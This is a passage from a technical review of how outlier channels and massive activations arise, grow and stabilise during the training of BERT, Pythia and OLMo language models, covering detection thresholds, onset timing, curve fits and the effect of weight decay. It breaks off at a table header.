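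Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the large weights recur in the same channel. Disabling BERT-base's two outlier channels in every layer raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling the same number of weights, chosen by the size of the bias regardless of channel, raised it to 3.42. Recurrence therefore seems to matter as well as magnitude, though not for each channel individually. Disabling one of the two channels alone raised the loss only to 2.44, less than disabling a matching number of large-bias weights did.

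### Why one rule can never select more than 2% of channels

Macocco and colleagues rank the absolute values of all activations in a layer, across all channels and 50,000 text fragments, and call the top 1% extreme. They call a channel an outlier if its median is extreme, which means it has extreme values on at least half of the inputs.

This puts a limit on the count that Macocco and colleagues do not discuss. With d channels and N inputs, there are dN activations, of which 0.01dN are extreme. Each outlier channel uses up at least N/2 of them, so the number of outlier channels is at most

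0.01dN / (N/2) = 0.02d.

Pythia-12B's stream has 5,120 channels, so the maximum is 102. If the outliers are extreme on every input, the maximum falls to 1%, or 51 channels.

The count can also drop sharply when a layer has too many outliers. Suppose 3% of its channels are far larger than the rest and similar to each other. Each is then in the top 1% of values on only about a third of inputs, which is too few for the rule to count any of them. A fall in this count during training could therefore mean that outliers had become more common.

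The criterion can also label channels as outliers when no axis is special. If every token's activation vector pointed in the same random direction, the largest 1% of channels would still qualify. This is unlikely to explain the published results, because Macocco and colleagues report outlier channels that are on average at least eight standard deviations above the mean absolute activation, much further than a random direction would produce.

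Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state a far more permissive rule. A Gaussian activation exceeds five times the median magnitude about once in 1,300 draws, so over 10,000 tokens nearly every channel would qualify at least once, with or without a privileged basis. But they report only 5 to 10 such channels per model, which suggests that their calculation was stricter than the formula they give.

### Fixed thresholds on small models and early checkpoints

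Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that the thresholds from Sun and colleagues do not work for small models. At the end of training, the largest activations in the third layer of Pythia-14M are much larger than the rest and sit in particular channels, as in larger models. But they are well below 100, and the model's largest max-to-median ratio is 83, compared with 2,350 for Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 for Pythia-12B. None of Pythia-14M's activations at the end of training therefore count as massive under the original rule.

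The same problem affects early checkpoints of large models. A ratio that ends at 2,350 has to pass through 83 first, so a threshold of 1,000 gives a later onset than a threshold of 50, and crossing either one doesn't mark a change in how the model works. Whether a channel crosses an absolute threshold also depends on the overall scale of the activations, which changes during training. If a channel is always four times the typical size and the typical size grows from 1 to 2, the channel grows from 4 to 8 and crosses the threshold of 6, although it stands out no more than before.

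To avoid this, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues drop the thresholds and track the max-to-median ratio in each layer. This works at every model size and checkpoint, but every layer has a largest activation, even in a newly initialised model where nothing stands out. Identifying an onset therefore still requires a cut-off, and the random-direction baseline only provides a minimum for it.

A fixed magnitude threshold can be too low as well as too high. In the survey of recent models, an estimated 10% of the activations in one layer of Gemma-2-27B are above 298, so the requirement of 100 excludes very little there, and whether an activation qualifies depends almost entirely on the ratio. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99% of activations are below 0.35, so a magnitude of 6, which would be unremarkable in the Gemma layer, is at least 17 times as large as almost all of them.

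## When do outlier channels first appear in the residual stream?

A newly initialised model has no outliers. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues plotted the largest activations of three Pythia models at step 0, the biggest with 12 billion parameters, and found no massive activations in any. Researchers who examined later checkpoints all conclude that outlier channels appear early in training, but the steps they report range from 2,000 to 80,000, and they did not all measure the same thing.

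### Two studies of BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium model, with eight layers and 512 channels, on a collection of books and saved it every 2,000 steps. They tracked the scale and bias weights of the LayerNorm at the end of each layer, rather than activations. All the scales start at 1 and all the biases at 0, so it is easy to see when a channel's weights diverge from the others during training.

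In the middle layer that Kovaleva and colleagues plotted, the scales and biases began to spread out after about 50,000 steps. By the end of training, one channel, number 417, had both a scale and a bias more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the model's token vectors had extreme values in the same channel. Channel 417 must have met the three-standard-deviation rule some time after the spread began, but the researchers do not say when.

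The training loss began to fall at about the same time as the outliers appeared, and the learning-rate schedule may be enough to explain this. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) note in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that both events coincide with the end of warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. While the learning rate is tiny, neither the loss nor the weights can move much. The timing might also suggest that the model needs outliers to learn, or that learning produces them, and Kovaleva and colleagues leave this question open.

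To study a larger model over a longer run, Puccetti and colleagues used the BERT-base checkpoints that Sellam and colleagues at Google released in 2022. These come every 20,000 steps until step 200,000, then every 100,000 steps until step 2 million. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. They then set a channel's LayerNorm scale and bias to zero in all 12 layers and measured the accuracy again.

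This model had two outlier channels, 218 and 674. Removing channel 218, alone or with channel 674, clearly reduced accuracy after step 80,000. Removing only channel 674 did not, and Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this channel became important later in training.

This method dates when the model came to depend on a channel, which may be well after the channel became large. Puccetti and colleagues report that the same two channels were outliers at every checkpoint. That can't be true at step 0, when all the scales are equal. If it is true from step 20,000, the channels were outliers for about 60,000 steps before removing them did clear damage. The test is also less sensitive at early checkpoints, because a model that does poorly on MNLI has less accuracy to lose.

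### Pythia-12B: large channels before useful ones

Macocco and colleagues give the most detailed timeline for a decoder. They examined the last layer of Pythia-12B at 15 checkpoints, using the first 100 words of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments as input. At each checkpoint, they counted the outlier channels and had the model predict the next token with and without them. The table shows nine of the checkpoints. Its last column shows how many more distinct tokens the model predicts when its outlier channels are set to zero.

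| Step | Tokens seen (billions) | Outlier channels | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Rise in different tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 7 | 26.4% | 26.5% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 22 | 29.6% | 29.4% | 6% |
| 4,000 | 8.4 | 38 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 10.5 | 42 | 32.4% | 30.7% | 15% |
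| 16,000 | 34 | 22 | 37.6% | 34.3% | 27% |
| 64,000 | 134 | 21 | 41.1% | 35.7% | 42% |
| 143,000 | 300 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 48% |

Macocco and colleagues found that a sizeable number of outlier channels emerged between steps 3,000 and 4,000. In the finished model, these channels push predictions towards frequent words, so removing them makes the predictions more varied. But the model already favoured frequent words before most of these channels emerged. At step 500, when it had only one outlier channel, it predicted just 667 different tokens and overused words such as "the", "that" and "and". Removing that channel made almost no difference, so the bias had another cause at that stage, and the outlier channels took over the role later.

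The model came to depend on its outlier channels gradually. As in BERT-base, channels seem to become large before they become important. Removing the outlier channels at step 3,000 lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. This is barely above noise, since removing the same number of random channels from the finished models that Macocco and colleagues tested never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Between steps 4,000 and 5,000, the drop grew from 0.4 to 1.7 points, although the number of outlier channels rose only from 38 to 42. At the end of training, there were 36 outlier channels, and removing them lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Only 11 of the 38 from step 4,000 were still among them.

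The onset in this one model depends on how it is defined. The last layer first had more than one outlier channel at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens) and at least half its final number at step 3,000 (6.3 billion tokens). Removing the outlier channels did not lower accuracy by more than one point until step 5,000 (10.5 billion tokens).

These results apply only to the last layer. Macocco and colleagues found that most outlier channels there are not outliers in earlier layers. They also measured activations after the final LayerNorm, whose learned scales and biases make some channels larger. In the finished model, 20 of the 39 channels with unusually large biases were outlier channels. The number of outlier channels could therefore rise because the LayerNorm changed, even if the residual stream feeding into it did not.

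### Earlier layers and other decoders

There is good evidence that outliers appear early in the rest of the residual stream, but little on exactly when. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, covers Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters at every thousandth training step. In all of them, the distribution of residual stream activations went from roughly Gaussian to heavy-tailed within the first few thousand steps. Some activations were too extreme for even a heavy-tailed distribution to account for.

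These histograms pool all tokens and channels, so they do not show whether the extreme values belong to fixed channels. He and colleagues address this with channel-RMS kurtosis, which averages over tokens before comparing channels. They plotted it for Pythia models over the course of training and found that it also rises from a low starting value. The average max-to-median ratio behaved in much the same way. They do not name the step at which the rise begins. They found that the most extreme kurtosis rarely occurs in the final layers, so the last-layer counts for Pythia-12B may not show when the strongest outliers in that model emerged.

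Massive activations in Pythia develop on a similar timetable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that the three channels with the largest activations at the sink token in the fully trained Pythia-410M were already the three largest by about step 4,000, or 8.4 billion tokens.

Nrusimha and colleagues recorded the inputs to four kinds of layer at each checkpoint of their one-billion-parameter model. Outlier channels were most common in the inputs to layers that read from the residual stream. They appeared "relatively early in training" and multiplied quickly, then their share of all channels declined slowly and levelled off. Nrusimha and colleagues don't give a token count for the onset.

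They then repeated the analysis on two public models of similar size, Pythia-6.9B and Ai2's OLMo-7B. Outliers developed early in both but took longer in OLMo. One possible reason is that they measured the stream after normalisation, which is how the layers that read from it receive it. Pythia's LayerNorm has learned scales and biases that can enlarge or shift a channel at that point. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) reports that the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B has neither. An outlier in OLMo therefore has to build up in the stream itself, which could take longer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the two models also differ in other ways.

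Merrill ran 500 documents through the OLMo checkpoints and also found that outliers emerge early in training, but again gave no specific training step. The outliers were most pronounced in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. After training, ten activations in that layer lay outside the range seen at initialisation. Typical activations shrank during the same run, which would account for part of the rise in any ratio of largest to typical activation.

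### Outlier channels shift away from zero

A channel can have a large average magnitude because its values vary widely around zero or because they cluster around a value far from zero. Nrusimha and colleagues looked at the distributions of individual channels over training. Channel 600, an ordinary channel, stayed roughly Gaussian with a mean of zero, while two of the largest outlier channels had values clustered around means far from zero. They suggest that this may be why quantisation methods that both shift and rescale channels work better than methods that only rescale them.

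The other studies fit this description. A LayerNorm bias adds the same number to a channel for every token, and Kovaleva and colleagues saw large biases develop in their outlier channel. Macocco and colleagues conclude that last-layer outliers act like a constant term favouring frequent words, and that the other channels have to outweigh this term when a rarer word is correct.

The shift also affects the measured onset, because measures based on absolute values change little at first. Take a Gaussian channel with a standard deviation of 1. If its mean moves from 0 to 0.3, its average absolute value rises by only 4.5%, but the move would be easy to detect in a signed average over 500,000 tokens. The outlier rule that Nrusimha and colleagues use requires six times the layer's average magnitude, so the channel's mean would have to reach nearly 5 to qualify. The reported onset could therefore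 come long after the channel began to move. Tracking each channel's signed average would give an earlier date, but it would also pick up small shifts that never grow into outliers.

### The onsets on one scale

Comparing the studies requires converting steps to tokens for both BERT and Pythia. Puccetti and colleagues give BERT's original batch size as 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens per step. If the released checkpoints used the same batches, step 80,000 corresponds to 10.5 billion tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues do not report a batch size. Their 50,000 steps would be 6.6 billion tokens at BERT's original batch size, or 1.6 billion with the batches of 128 sequences of 256 tokens that Puccetti and colleagues used for their own BERT-medium models.

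He et al. also trained their own models, which give upper limits on how many tokens it takes for outlier channels to appear. Their 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.9 billion tokens, and its kurtosis, averaged over layers, passed 600 during training. Their 130-million-parameter models were trained on 0.33 billion tokens of computer code (80,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each).

| Study and model | Sign of onset | Steps | Tokens (billions) | Share of training |
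|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues, BERT-medium | LayerNorm weights diverge | About 50,000 | 1.6–6.6 (estimate) | About 20% |
| Puccetti and colleagues, BERT-base | Removing channel 218 reduces accuracy | After 80,000 | 10.5 (estimate) | 4% |
| Conjecture, Pythia 19M–1.3B | Activations become heavy-tailed | First few thousand | Roughly 4–10 | 1–3% |
| Macocco and colleagues, Pythia-12B | More than one outlier channel in the last layer | 2,000 | 4.2 | 1.4% |
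| Macocco and colleagues, Pythia-12B | Removing the channels costs over one point of accuracy | 5,000 | 10.5 | 3.5% |
| He and colleagues, 7B model | Average kurtosis above 600 | Under 20,000 | Under 5.9 | No date |
| He and colleagues, 130M models | Kurtosis becomes large | Under 80,000 | Under 0.33 | No date |
| Nrusimha and colleagues, 1B model | Channels over six times the average magnitude | No date | Early in a run of 50 | No date |

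Most of the dated onsets fall between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, which looks like agreement. But the small models that He and colleagues trained on code rule out a fixed number of tokens as the explanation. They developed strong outliers before they had seen as much text as Pythia sees in 160 steps. (He and colleagues put their peak kurtosis at over four orders of magnitude above the starting value. With 768 channels the measure can only range from 1 to 768, so that factor can't be right as stated, but the rise was large with every kind of normalisation they tried.)

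The number of weight updates is a better candidate. The code models saw few tokens but received 80,000 updates, far more than the 2,000–5,000 that Pythia-12B needed. The BERT models took tens of thousands of updates, but their dates are inconclusive because one may reflect the warm-up schedule and the other marks when a channel became important, not when it became large. He and colleagues also trained models on one billion tokens of code with different batch sizes, and therefore different numbers of updates. Outliers formed in every run that used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, so all of those runs had enough updates.

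The share of training completed is a poor guide to when outlier channels appear because it depends on how long the developers choose to train. Step 3,000 is 2% of the way through Pythia-12B's training, but it would be 13% if the run had ended at 50 billion tokens, as the run by Nrusimha and colleagues did.

The studies disagree most when onset is dated by how much the model has learned. In BERT-medium, the outlier weights began to diverge just as the loss began to fall, when the model had learned very little. Pythia-12B had 22 outlier channels at step 3,000, when its accuracy was 29.6%, already more than two-thirds of the final 43.0%. "Early" therefore means near the beginning of learning for BERT-medium, but for Pythia-12B it means near the beginning of a long run in which most of the improvement comes quickly.

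### What limits the dating

In Pythia-12B, the number of outlier channels rose from 1 to 7 to 22 to 38 at successive checkpoints about 2.1 billion tokens apart. The public checkpoints can't show whether the most important changes happened within a few hundred steps or were spread evenly over thousands. For BERT-base, the checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, or about 2.6 billion tokens under the same assumption as before.

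*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses 29 checkpoints for five sizes of Pythia, spaced geometrically to sample early training more densely. It compares models trained from two random seeds and measures how much better they match along their own axes than along random ones. This tests for a privileged basis more directly than looking for large channels does, and the checkpoints cover the first 512 steps well. They can't add detail between steps 1,000 and 5,000, where only every thousandth step is available.

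For some models, the public checkpoints start too late to show when outlier channels first appear. Macocco and colleagues wanted to repeat their analysis on OLMo2-13B, but at its first available checkpoint the outlier channels already behaved as they do in the finished model. That checkpoint therefore gives only an upper limit on when they appeared.

Missing early checkpoints can also distort conclusions about the rest of training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) demonstrates this for a different part of the model, the matrix that turns the last layer's output into predictions. It fits one set of features to many checkpoints of Pythia-1B and finds that 24.1% of the features peak early and then decay. When the fit used checkpoints starting at step 256, the share fell to 0.02% for the same model. If outlier channels can also appear briefly and fade, a study that begins late might describe the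 surviving channels as the only ones that ever formed.

Weight and activation measurements can give different emergence dates for the same model. In the models Conjecture studied, the activations became heavy-tailed within a few thousand steps, but the distribution of attention weights changed shape only around step 20,000. Merrill found a similar mismatch in OLMo. The activation outliers emerged early, but one measure of how unevenly the weights are distributed fell at first and began to rise only after 40,000 steps. A second weight measure, the largest weight divided by the median, increased during training. The BERT-medium date comes from LayerNorm weights, which act directly on the layer's output, so it is probably closer to an activation date than a date from most other weights would be.

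BERT is also an encoder, which processes the whole text at once and usually predicts only the 15% of tokens that are hidden, whereas a decoder like Pythia makes a prediction at nearly every position. After 10.5 billion tokens, BERT has made only about 1.6 billion predictions. Counted in predictions, BERT-base's onset would come well before most of the dates for Pythia-12B. The channels may also have different functions in the two models. When Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers from BERT-base, it predicted frequent words more often, but Pythia-12B predicted them less often after Macocco and colleagues removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different kinds of model and the different definitions of an outlier may explain the contrast.

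The emergence times for BERT-medium, BERT-base and Pythia-12B each come from a single training run, so it is unclear how much they would vary with the random seed. Sellam and colleagues released checkpoints for five runs of BERT-base that differ only in their seed, and Puccetti and colleagues used one of these runs. Repeating their test on the other four would show whether step 80,000 is typical.

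## How do outlier channels grow after they appear, and do they peak?

Macocco and colleagues counted outlier channels in Pythia-12B, but a count does not show how large each channel becomes. The most detailed evidence on size comes from two studies of massive activations with some authors in common. Both track the largest activation in a layer, usually at the sink token, so their results may not apply to channels that are large at most tokens.

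### A curve with five parameters

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the max-to-median ratio in all 188 layers of nine Pythia models. They fitted a curve to each layer's average over ten text sequences, using at least 37 regularly spaced checkpoints of each model. They found two shapes. In some layers, mostly near the start and end of the network, the ratio rose quickly, peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then fell. In the middle layers, it climbed more and more slowly until training ended. One formula covers both:

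f(t) = A e^(−κx) log x + K, where x = γt + t₀.

Here t is the training step, and x is a rescaled training time that starts at t₀ and increases by γ with each step. The logarithm makes the curve rise quickly at first and then slowly, while the exponential eventually brings it back down. A larger κ makes the decline start earlier. (The paper writes λ instead of κ, but λ is also the usual symbol for weight decay, which comes up below.) A sets the height of the rise, and K is the level the curve approaches as the exponential decays to zero.

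The slope of the curve is Aγe^(−κx)(1/x − κ log x), so the curve peaks where κx log x = 1. The table shows two invented examples, both with t₀ = 1. The early-peak example uses A = 1,000, κ = 0.368, γ = 1/10,000 and K = 100. The slow-climb example uses A = 500, κ = 0.001, γ = 1/1,000 and K = 10.

| Step | Early peak | Slow climb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 164 | 356 |
| 10,000 | 432 | 1,196 |
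| 17,000 | 468 | 1,429 |
| 60,000 | 248 | 1,944 |
| 143,000 (end of Pythia's training) | 110 | 2,162 |
| 190,000 | 102 | 2,180 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,280 |

The first curve peaks at about step 17,000 and has almost returned to K by the end of training. The second has the same form but peaks at about step 190,000, after a Pythia run ends, so only its rise would be visible during the run. Both curves start at K because log x is zero when x = 1. With a smaller t₀, a curve can start below K.

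### How much the fit shows

The formula describes how the ratio changed in Pythia well. The average R² across the 188 layers was 0.984, where 1 would mean that the curve reproduces all the variation in a series. The average for each model ranged from 0.931 at 14 million parameters to 0.996 at 1.4 billion.

The formula's fit is weaker evidence of an underlying law. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar ratios, so 37 of them carry much less information than 37 independent measurements would. A formula with five adjustable parameters can also fit most smooth curves that rise and then flatten or turn down. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose the formula after looking at the data, and they call its theoretical justification an open question.

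They also tried simpler formulas. The best has three parameters and describes how a damped spring responds to a sudden constant force, rising to a plateau and sometimes overshooting it first. The table comparing the formulas seems to have mislabelled columns, because its scores match the main results almost exactly if the model sizes are read in alphabetical order (1.4B, 12B, 14M and so on). With that correction, the spring formula has an average R² of 0.962 to 0.982 in the six models with at least 410 million parameters, compared with 0.963 to 0.996 for the five-parameter curve. It fits the three smallest models much worse, with scores of 0.63, 0.80 and 0.91.

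In the larger models, two formulas fit almost equally well but predict different values beyond the end of training. The spring formula settles at its plateau, while the five-parameter curve eventually returns to K. Fitting both to the first half of training and checking their predictions against the second half would be a stronger test than comparing how well they fit the same data used to fit them.

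Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues say that the ratio in the middle layers would keep rising if training continued. But they allowed only positive values of κ in their formula, which means that any rising curve eventually turns down. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe layers that would need more than 143,000 steps to reach their predicted peaks. Pythia's training stopped at 143,000 steps, so its checkpoints can't show whether the ratio would peak later. They also provide little evidence about when a late peak would occur, because the slow climb in the table gains less than 1% between the end of training and its peak, which is smaller than the 2% standard error of the measurements.

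The team also tested whether a model's architecture predicts the five parameters, using each layer's position and the model's dimensions. On held-out layers, the best predictor accounted for 85% of the variance in K but only 6% of the variance in γ, which sets the pace of the curve. Architecture therefore seems to predict the level at which the fitted ratio settles better than when it gets there. All the layers came from nine models in one family, so even the result for K may not apply to other families.

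### Faulty checkpoints

At least one public Pythia checkpoint contains the wrong weights, which can make a curve fitted to the checkpoints unreliable. *Learning to Read Out* found a symptom of this when it used the output matrices of later Pythia-1B checkpoints to turn last-layer vectors from step 47,000 into predictions. The prediction error was 2.50 nats with the matrix from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000 and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. Since the vectors were the same each time, the matrix from step 116,000 must have caused the spike. Pythia-160M showed no such spike.

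*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) had already traced the cause to the checkpoint file for step 116,000, which appears to come from a different training run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000, on either side of it, are nearly identical. It is also the only Pythia-1B checkpoint that went through a different release process. The fault dates from the first upload, so downloading the file again doesn't help. The paper excluded every measurement that depended on this file.

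The bad file may be among the points that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted for Pythia-1B. Taking every 4,000th step up to 140,000, plus the final step, gives exactly 37 checkpoints and includes step 116,000. The error might barely change the ratio, because another run of a similar model could have a similar ratio. It could distort a plot of one channel more, because different runs can have different outlier channels. The channel could seem to collapse at step 116,000 and recover 1,000 steps later.

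*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports a different problem with Pythia-2.8B. Widely copied files for the standard version of the model duplicate those of the version trained on deduplicated data, and a community report also found identical files across early steps. Repeated files would make any measurement look constant over those steps. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues describe their 2.8B series as noisier than the rest, though that may have another cause. The paper recommends computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, for every checkpoint and confirming that no two match. This would catch duplicates but not the fault in Pythia-1B, because the wrong file there is unique. Measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints' weights would catch that fault.

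### The ratio can rise while the activation falls

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also follows growth more closely in models trained for the study. The main one has 51 million parameters, eight layers and a residual stream 512 channels wide. It trained for 40,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. Its activations on the same 24 sequences were recorded every 50 steps, far more often than Pythia's checkpoints allow. The five-parameter curve again fitted the ratio well, with an R² of 0.999 in layer 5.

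The ratio in that layer rose throughout training and reached about 400. The massive activation itself peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. The ratio kept rising because the median activation fell even faster. In general,

growth rate of the ratio = growth rate of the largest activation − growth rate of the median.

The ratio therefore peaks when the largest activation and the median have equal growth rates, which may not be when the activation itself peaks. In a Pythia layer whose ratio climbed until the end of training, the massive activation could have been shrinking for most of the run if the median was shrinking faster. Similarly, a falling ratio could reflect a rising median rather than a shrinking activation. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues suggest that the turning point in the ratio may mark a two-stage process in how language models learn. Supporting that would require measurements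 of the activations themselves, because the ratio can change direction when the largest activation does not.

Other activations also rise and then fall, not just massive ones. At the sink token of the 51-million-parameter model, all 98 sizeable channels in layer 2 and 382 of 398 in layer 5 did so. Larger channels tended to peak later, but the relationship was loose. The run ended at step 40,000 and missed any later peaks, which distorts the trend among the largest channels.

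### What happens without weight decay

Since nearly all channels began to decline, the researchers looked for a cause that acts on the whole model. Weight decay is an obvious candidate. At every step, the AdamW optimiser shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ, whether or not this improves predictions. Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, which was 0.1 in this study.

Two runs resumed training from the same checkpoint near the peak, one with weight decay and one without. Both used the same batches in the same order and kept the optimiser's accumulated averages. Over the next 8,000 steps, the median absolute activation served as an indicator of overall scale.

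| Continuation | Median activation |
|---|---|
| No weight decay | Kept rising |
| Weight decay, constant learning rate | Fell by 11% |
| Weight decay, learning rate falling on schedule | Fell by 18% |

The runs with a constant learning rate differed only in weight decay, so their results are good evidence that weight decay caused the overall decline in this model. The falling learning rate made the decline larger but was not necessary for it.

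The evidence is weaker for the massive activation, which was noisier. It levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling. If it had stayed exactly flat while the median fell by 11%, its ratio to the median would have risen by 12%, so weight decay can apparently make an outlier more prominent without making it larger.

The researchers also compared decay coefficients (λ) of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, this time with the usual falling learning rate. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower. The peak step fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of λ, and with no decay there was no peak in the period they observed. The peak magnitude was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so quadrupling λ roughly halved the peak. Estimates of the exponent ranged from −0.51 to −0.57. Four settings in one small model show the direction of the effect but do not establish that either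 formula holds elsewhere.

### A balance between growth and decay

The paper explains the peak as the point where weight decay catches up with the optimiser's push towards larger weights. Let w be the weights that write to the massive activation's channel, and assume that the magnitude m of the activation is proportional to their overall size, ‖w‖. AdamW updates these weights at each step by

w ← w − η(g + λw).

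Here g is the preconditioned gradient. Adam averages recent gradients and divides each weight's average by the typical size of its gradients. To find how the length of w changes, expand the square of the updated vector and drop the small term in η²:

change in ‖w‖² per step ≈ −2η(⟨w, g⟩ + λ‖w‖²) = 2η‖w‖²(G − λ), where G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖².

Here ⟨w, g⟩ is a dot product, so G measures how strongly the optimiser pushes w further in its current direction, relative to the size of w. The weights grow while G > λ and stop growing when G = λ.

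This account depends on Adam dividing each gradient by its typical size. A gradient that is tiny but always points the same way has a tiny typical size too, so the division turns it into a substantial update. In Pythia-410M, where λ is 0.01, G calculated from raw gradients is only about 0.0001, far too small to offset decay. After the division, G for the large channels was above 0.01 at steps 16,000, 32,000 and 48,000, while G for randomly chosen channels stayed near zero.

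The balance condition alone does not give the height of the peak, which depends on how the push changes as the activation grows. The researchers assume that G‖w‖ is proportional to some power of the magnitude, m^q. Dividing by ‖w‖, which is assumed proportional to m, makes G proportional to m^(q−1). Setting G equal to λ then gives

m_peak ∝ λ^(−1/(1−q)).

The measured exponent of −1/2 requires q = −1, so the push weakens in proportion to 1/m. The researchers chose this value of q to match the experiment rather than deriving it from the theory, so the agreement on peak height does not test the theory.

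It does lead to a prediction about growth before the peak. With q = −1, a constant learning rate and weights that start near zero, the equation has the solution

‖w‖² = (c/λ)(1 − e^(−2ηλt)),

where c is a constant that sets the strength of the push. Early on, this is approximately 2ηct, so ‖w‖ should grow as the square root of the number of steps. The researchers did observe square-root growth before the peak.

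Neither the square-root growth nor the exponent of −1/2 is unique to this mechanism. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) gives √(ηC/2λ) as the norm at which a vector of C weights settles under AdamW. In that case, the growth comes from the η² term that the derivation above drops. An update at right angles to w still makes it slightly longer. If such updates add about η²C to ‖w‖² at each step, ‖w‖ again grows with the square root of the number of steps and then levels off at a limit proportional to λ^(−1/2), even without a consistent push to enlarge the channel. That analysis applies to weights whose overall scale does not affect the model's output, which is only partly true here.

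The better evidence for a real push is the direct measurement of G. The researchers report that G nearly balanced the decay at the peak. If random sideways updates caused all the growth, G would be near zero.

### Why the balance does not explain the decline

The solution above levels off at √(c/λ) and never falls, so a decline requires something else to change. The weights that write to the channel shrank only under strong weight decay. At the standard setting of λ = 0.1, ‖w‖ grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the massive activation was declining, so shrinking weights do not explain that decline. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, which implies that the activation itself dropped by about 19%.

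The assumption that m is proportional to ‖w‖ therefore fails after the peak. The inputs to these weights must have become smaller or less aligned with them, or the contributions from different layers must have started to cancel. The researchers did not establish which. Because ‖w‖ kept growing, G must still have been slightly above λ when the activation began to fall. The balance condition therefore gives only the approximate time of the peak, even in the model they developed it for.

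In the solution above, the weights approach their limit over roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps. At each run's highest learning rate, this is about 8,000 steps for the 51-million-parameter model, which fits a peak near step 20,000. Pythia's decay coefficient is ten times smaller, and the same calculation gives 50,000 steps for Pythia-70M and more than 400,000 for Pythia-12B. The weights in the larger models should therefore still have been growing when training stopped, which would fit the slow climbs in the ratio. But the largest channels in Pythia-410M rose and then declined mildly before step 143,000, although G was above λ when last measured, at step 48,000. As in the small model, the activation may have begun to fall while its weights were still growing.

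Weight decay is also too slow to be the only control on the size of a massive activation. In another experiment, the researchers doubled the weights that write to the massive activation in the small model and resumed training for 300 steps. Weight decay could have shrunk those weights by at most 1.8% in that time, but training removed 73% of the excess that the doubling had added to the sink token's root-mean-square. When the researchers produced the same excess by enlarging the 16 largest channels together, training removed 71%. When they set the massive activation's weights to zero, training rebuilt the activation.

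These corrections did not depend on weight decay, so they must come from the gradients of the prediction loss. They also seem to act on the sink token's overall scale more than on any one channel, since the two ways of enlarging it gave almost the same result. It is less clear why an oversized activation would raise the loss. The researchers tested whether it does so by distorting the direction of the sink token's vector, but found no clear evidence of this.

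## Do the same channels stay outliers throughout training?

The set of outlier channels changes a lot in the first few thousand training steps. After that, the very largest channels tend to stay the same, but a wider set of outliers can keep changing for most of training. Researchers have to record channel numbers at each checkpoint to see these changes, because a growth curve for a layer's largest activation does not identify the channel and can stay smooth when one channel overtakes another.

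### The largest channels settle early

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* ranks channels by their magnitude at the sink token. In its 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation moved from channel 221 to channel 308 and then to channel 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000 until the run ended at step 40,000. Channel 308 was still in the top three at the end, but channel 221 was not. In Pythia-410M, channels 357, 130 and 966 held the top three ranks from about step 4,000 to step 143,000. The top three were also the same for ten unrelated passages of text.

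The order below the top three took longer to settle. The rank correlation between the channels' order at step 8,000 and at the end of training was about 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. One channel stayed in fourth place for a while and then shrank dramatically.

The two models settled after similar numbers of steps but very different amounts of text. The small model processes 49,152 tokens per step, so it had trained on about 0.25 billion tokens by step 5,000, while Pythia-410M had trained on 8.4 billion by step 4,000. This fits the earlier evidence that weight updates matter more than tokens for the onset of outliers, although two models are too few to confirm it.

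Dong and colleagues saw a similar change in two models they trained in 4-bit arithmetic, one from the Qwen3 family and one with gated linear attention. They recorded activations at the projection layers, which are the weight matrices inside the attention and feed-forward blocks. Between steps 400 and 5,400, the largest spikes drifted from channel to channel. Between steps 14,200 and 20,400, they stayed in a few fixed "hot channels". The switch could have happened at any time between steps 5,400 and 14,200, and the early drift partly overlaps with the 2,000-step warm-up. The evidence comes from plots of a few checkpoints, without a count of how many channels stayed the same.

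Dong and colleagues' training method uses this stability. It identifies the channels with the largest rounding errors and corrects for those errors in later matrix products, without reselecting the channels at every step. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the full method reduced the gap in final loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.59%. This result does not show how long each channel stays an outlier, because the paper describes the selection both as fixed and as periodically updated.

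### Turnover lasts longer in the last layer of Pythia-12B

For the last layer of Pythia-12B, Macocco and colleagues report how many of each checkpoint's outlier channels are also among the 36 outlier channels in the finished model.

| Step | Outlier channels | Also outliers at the end | Share of current set | Share of final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
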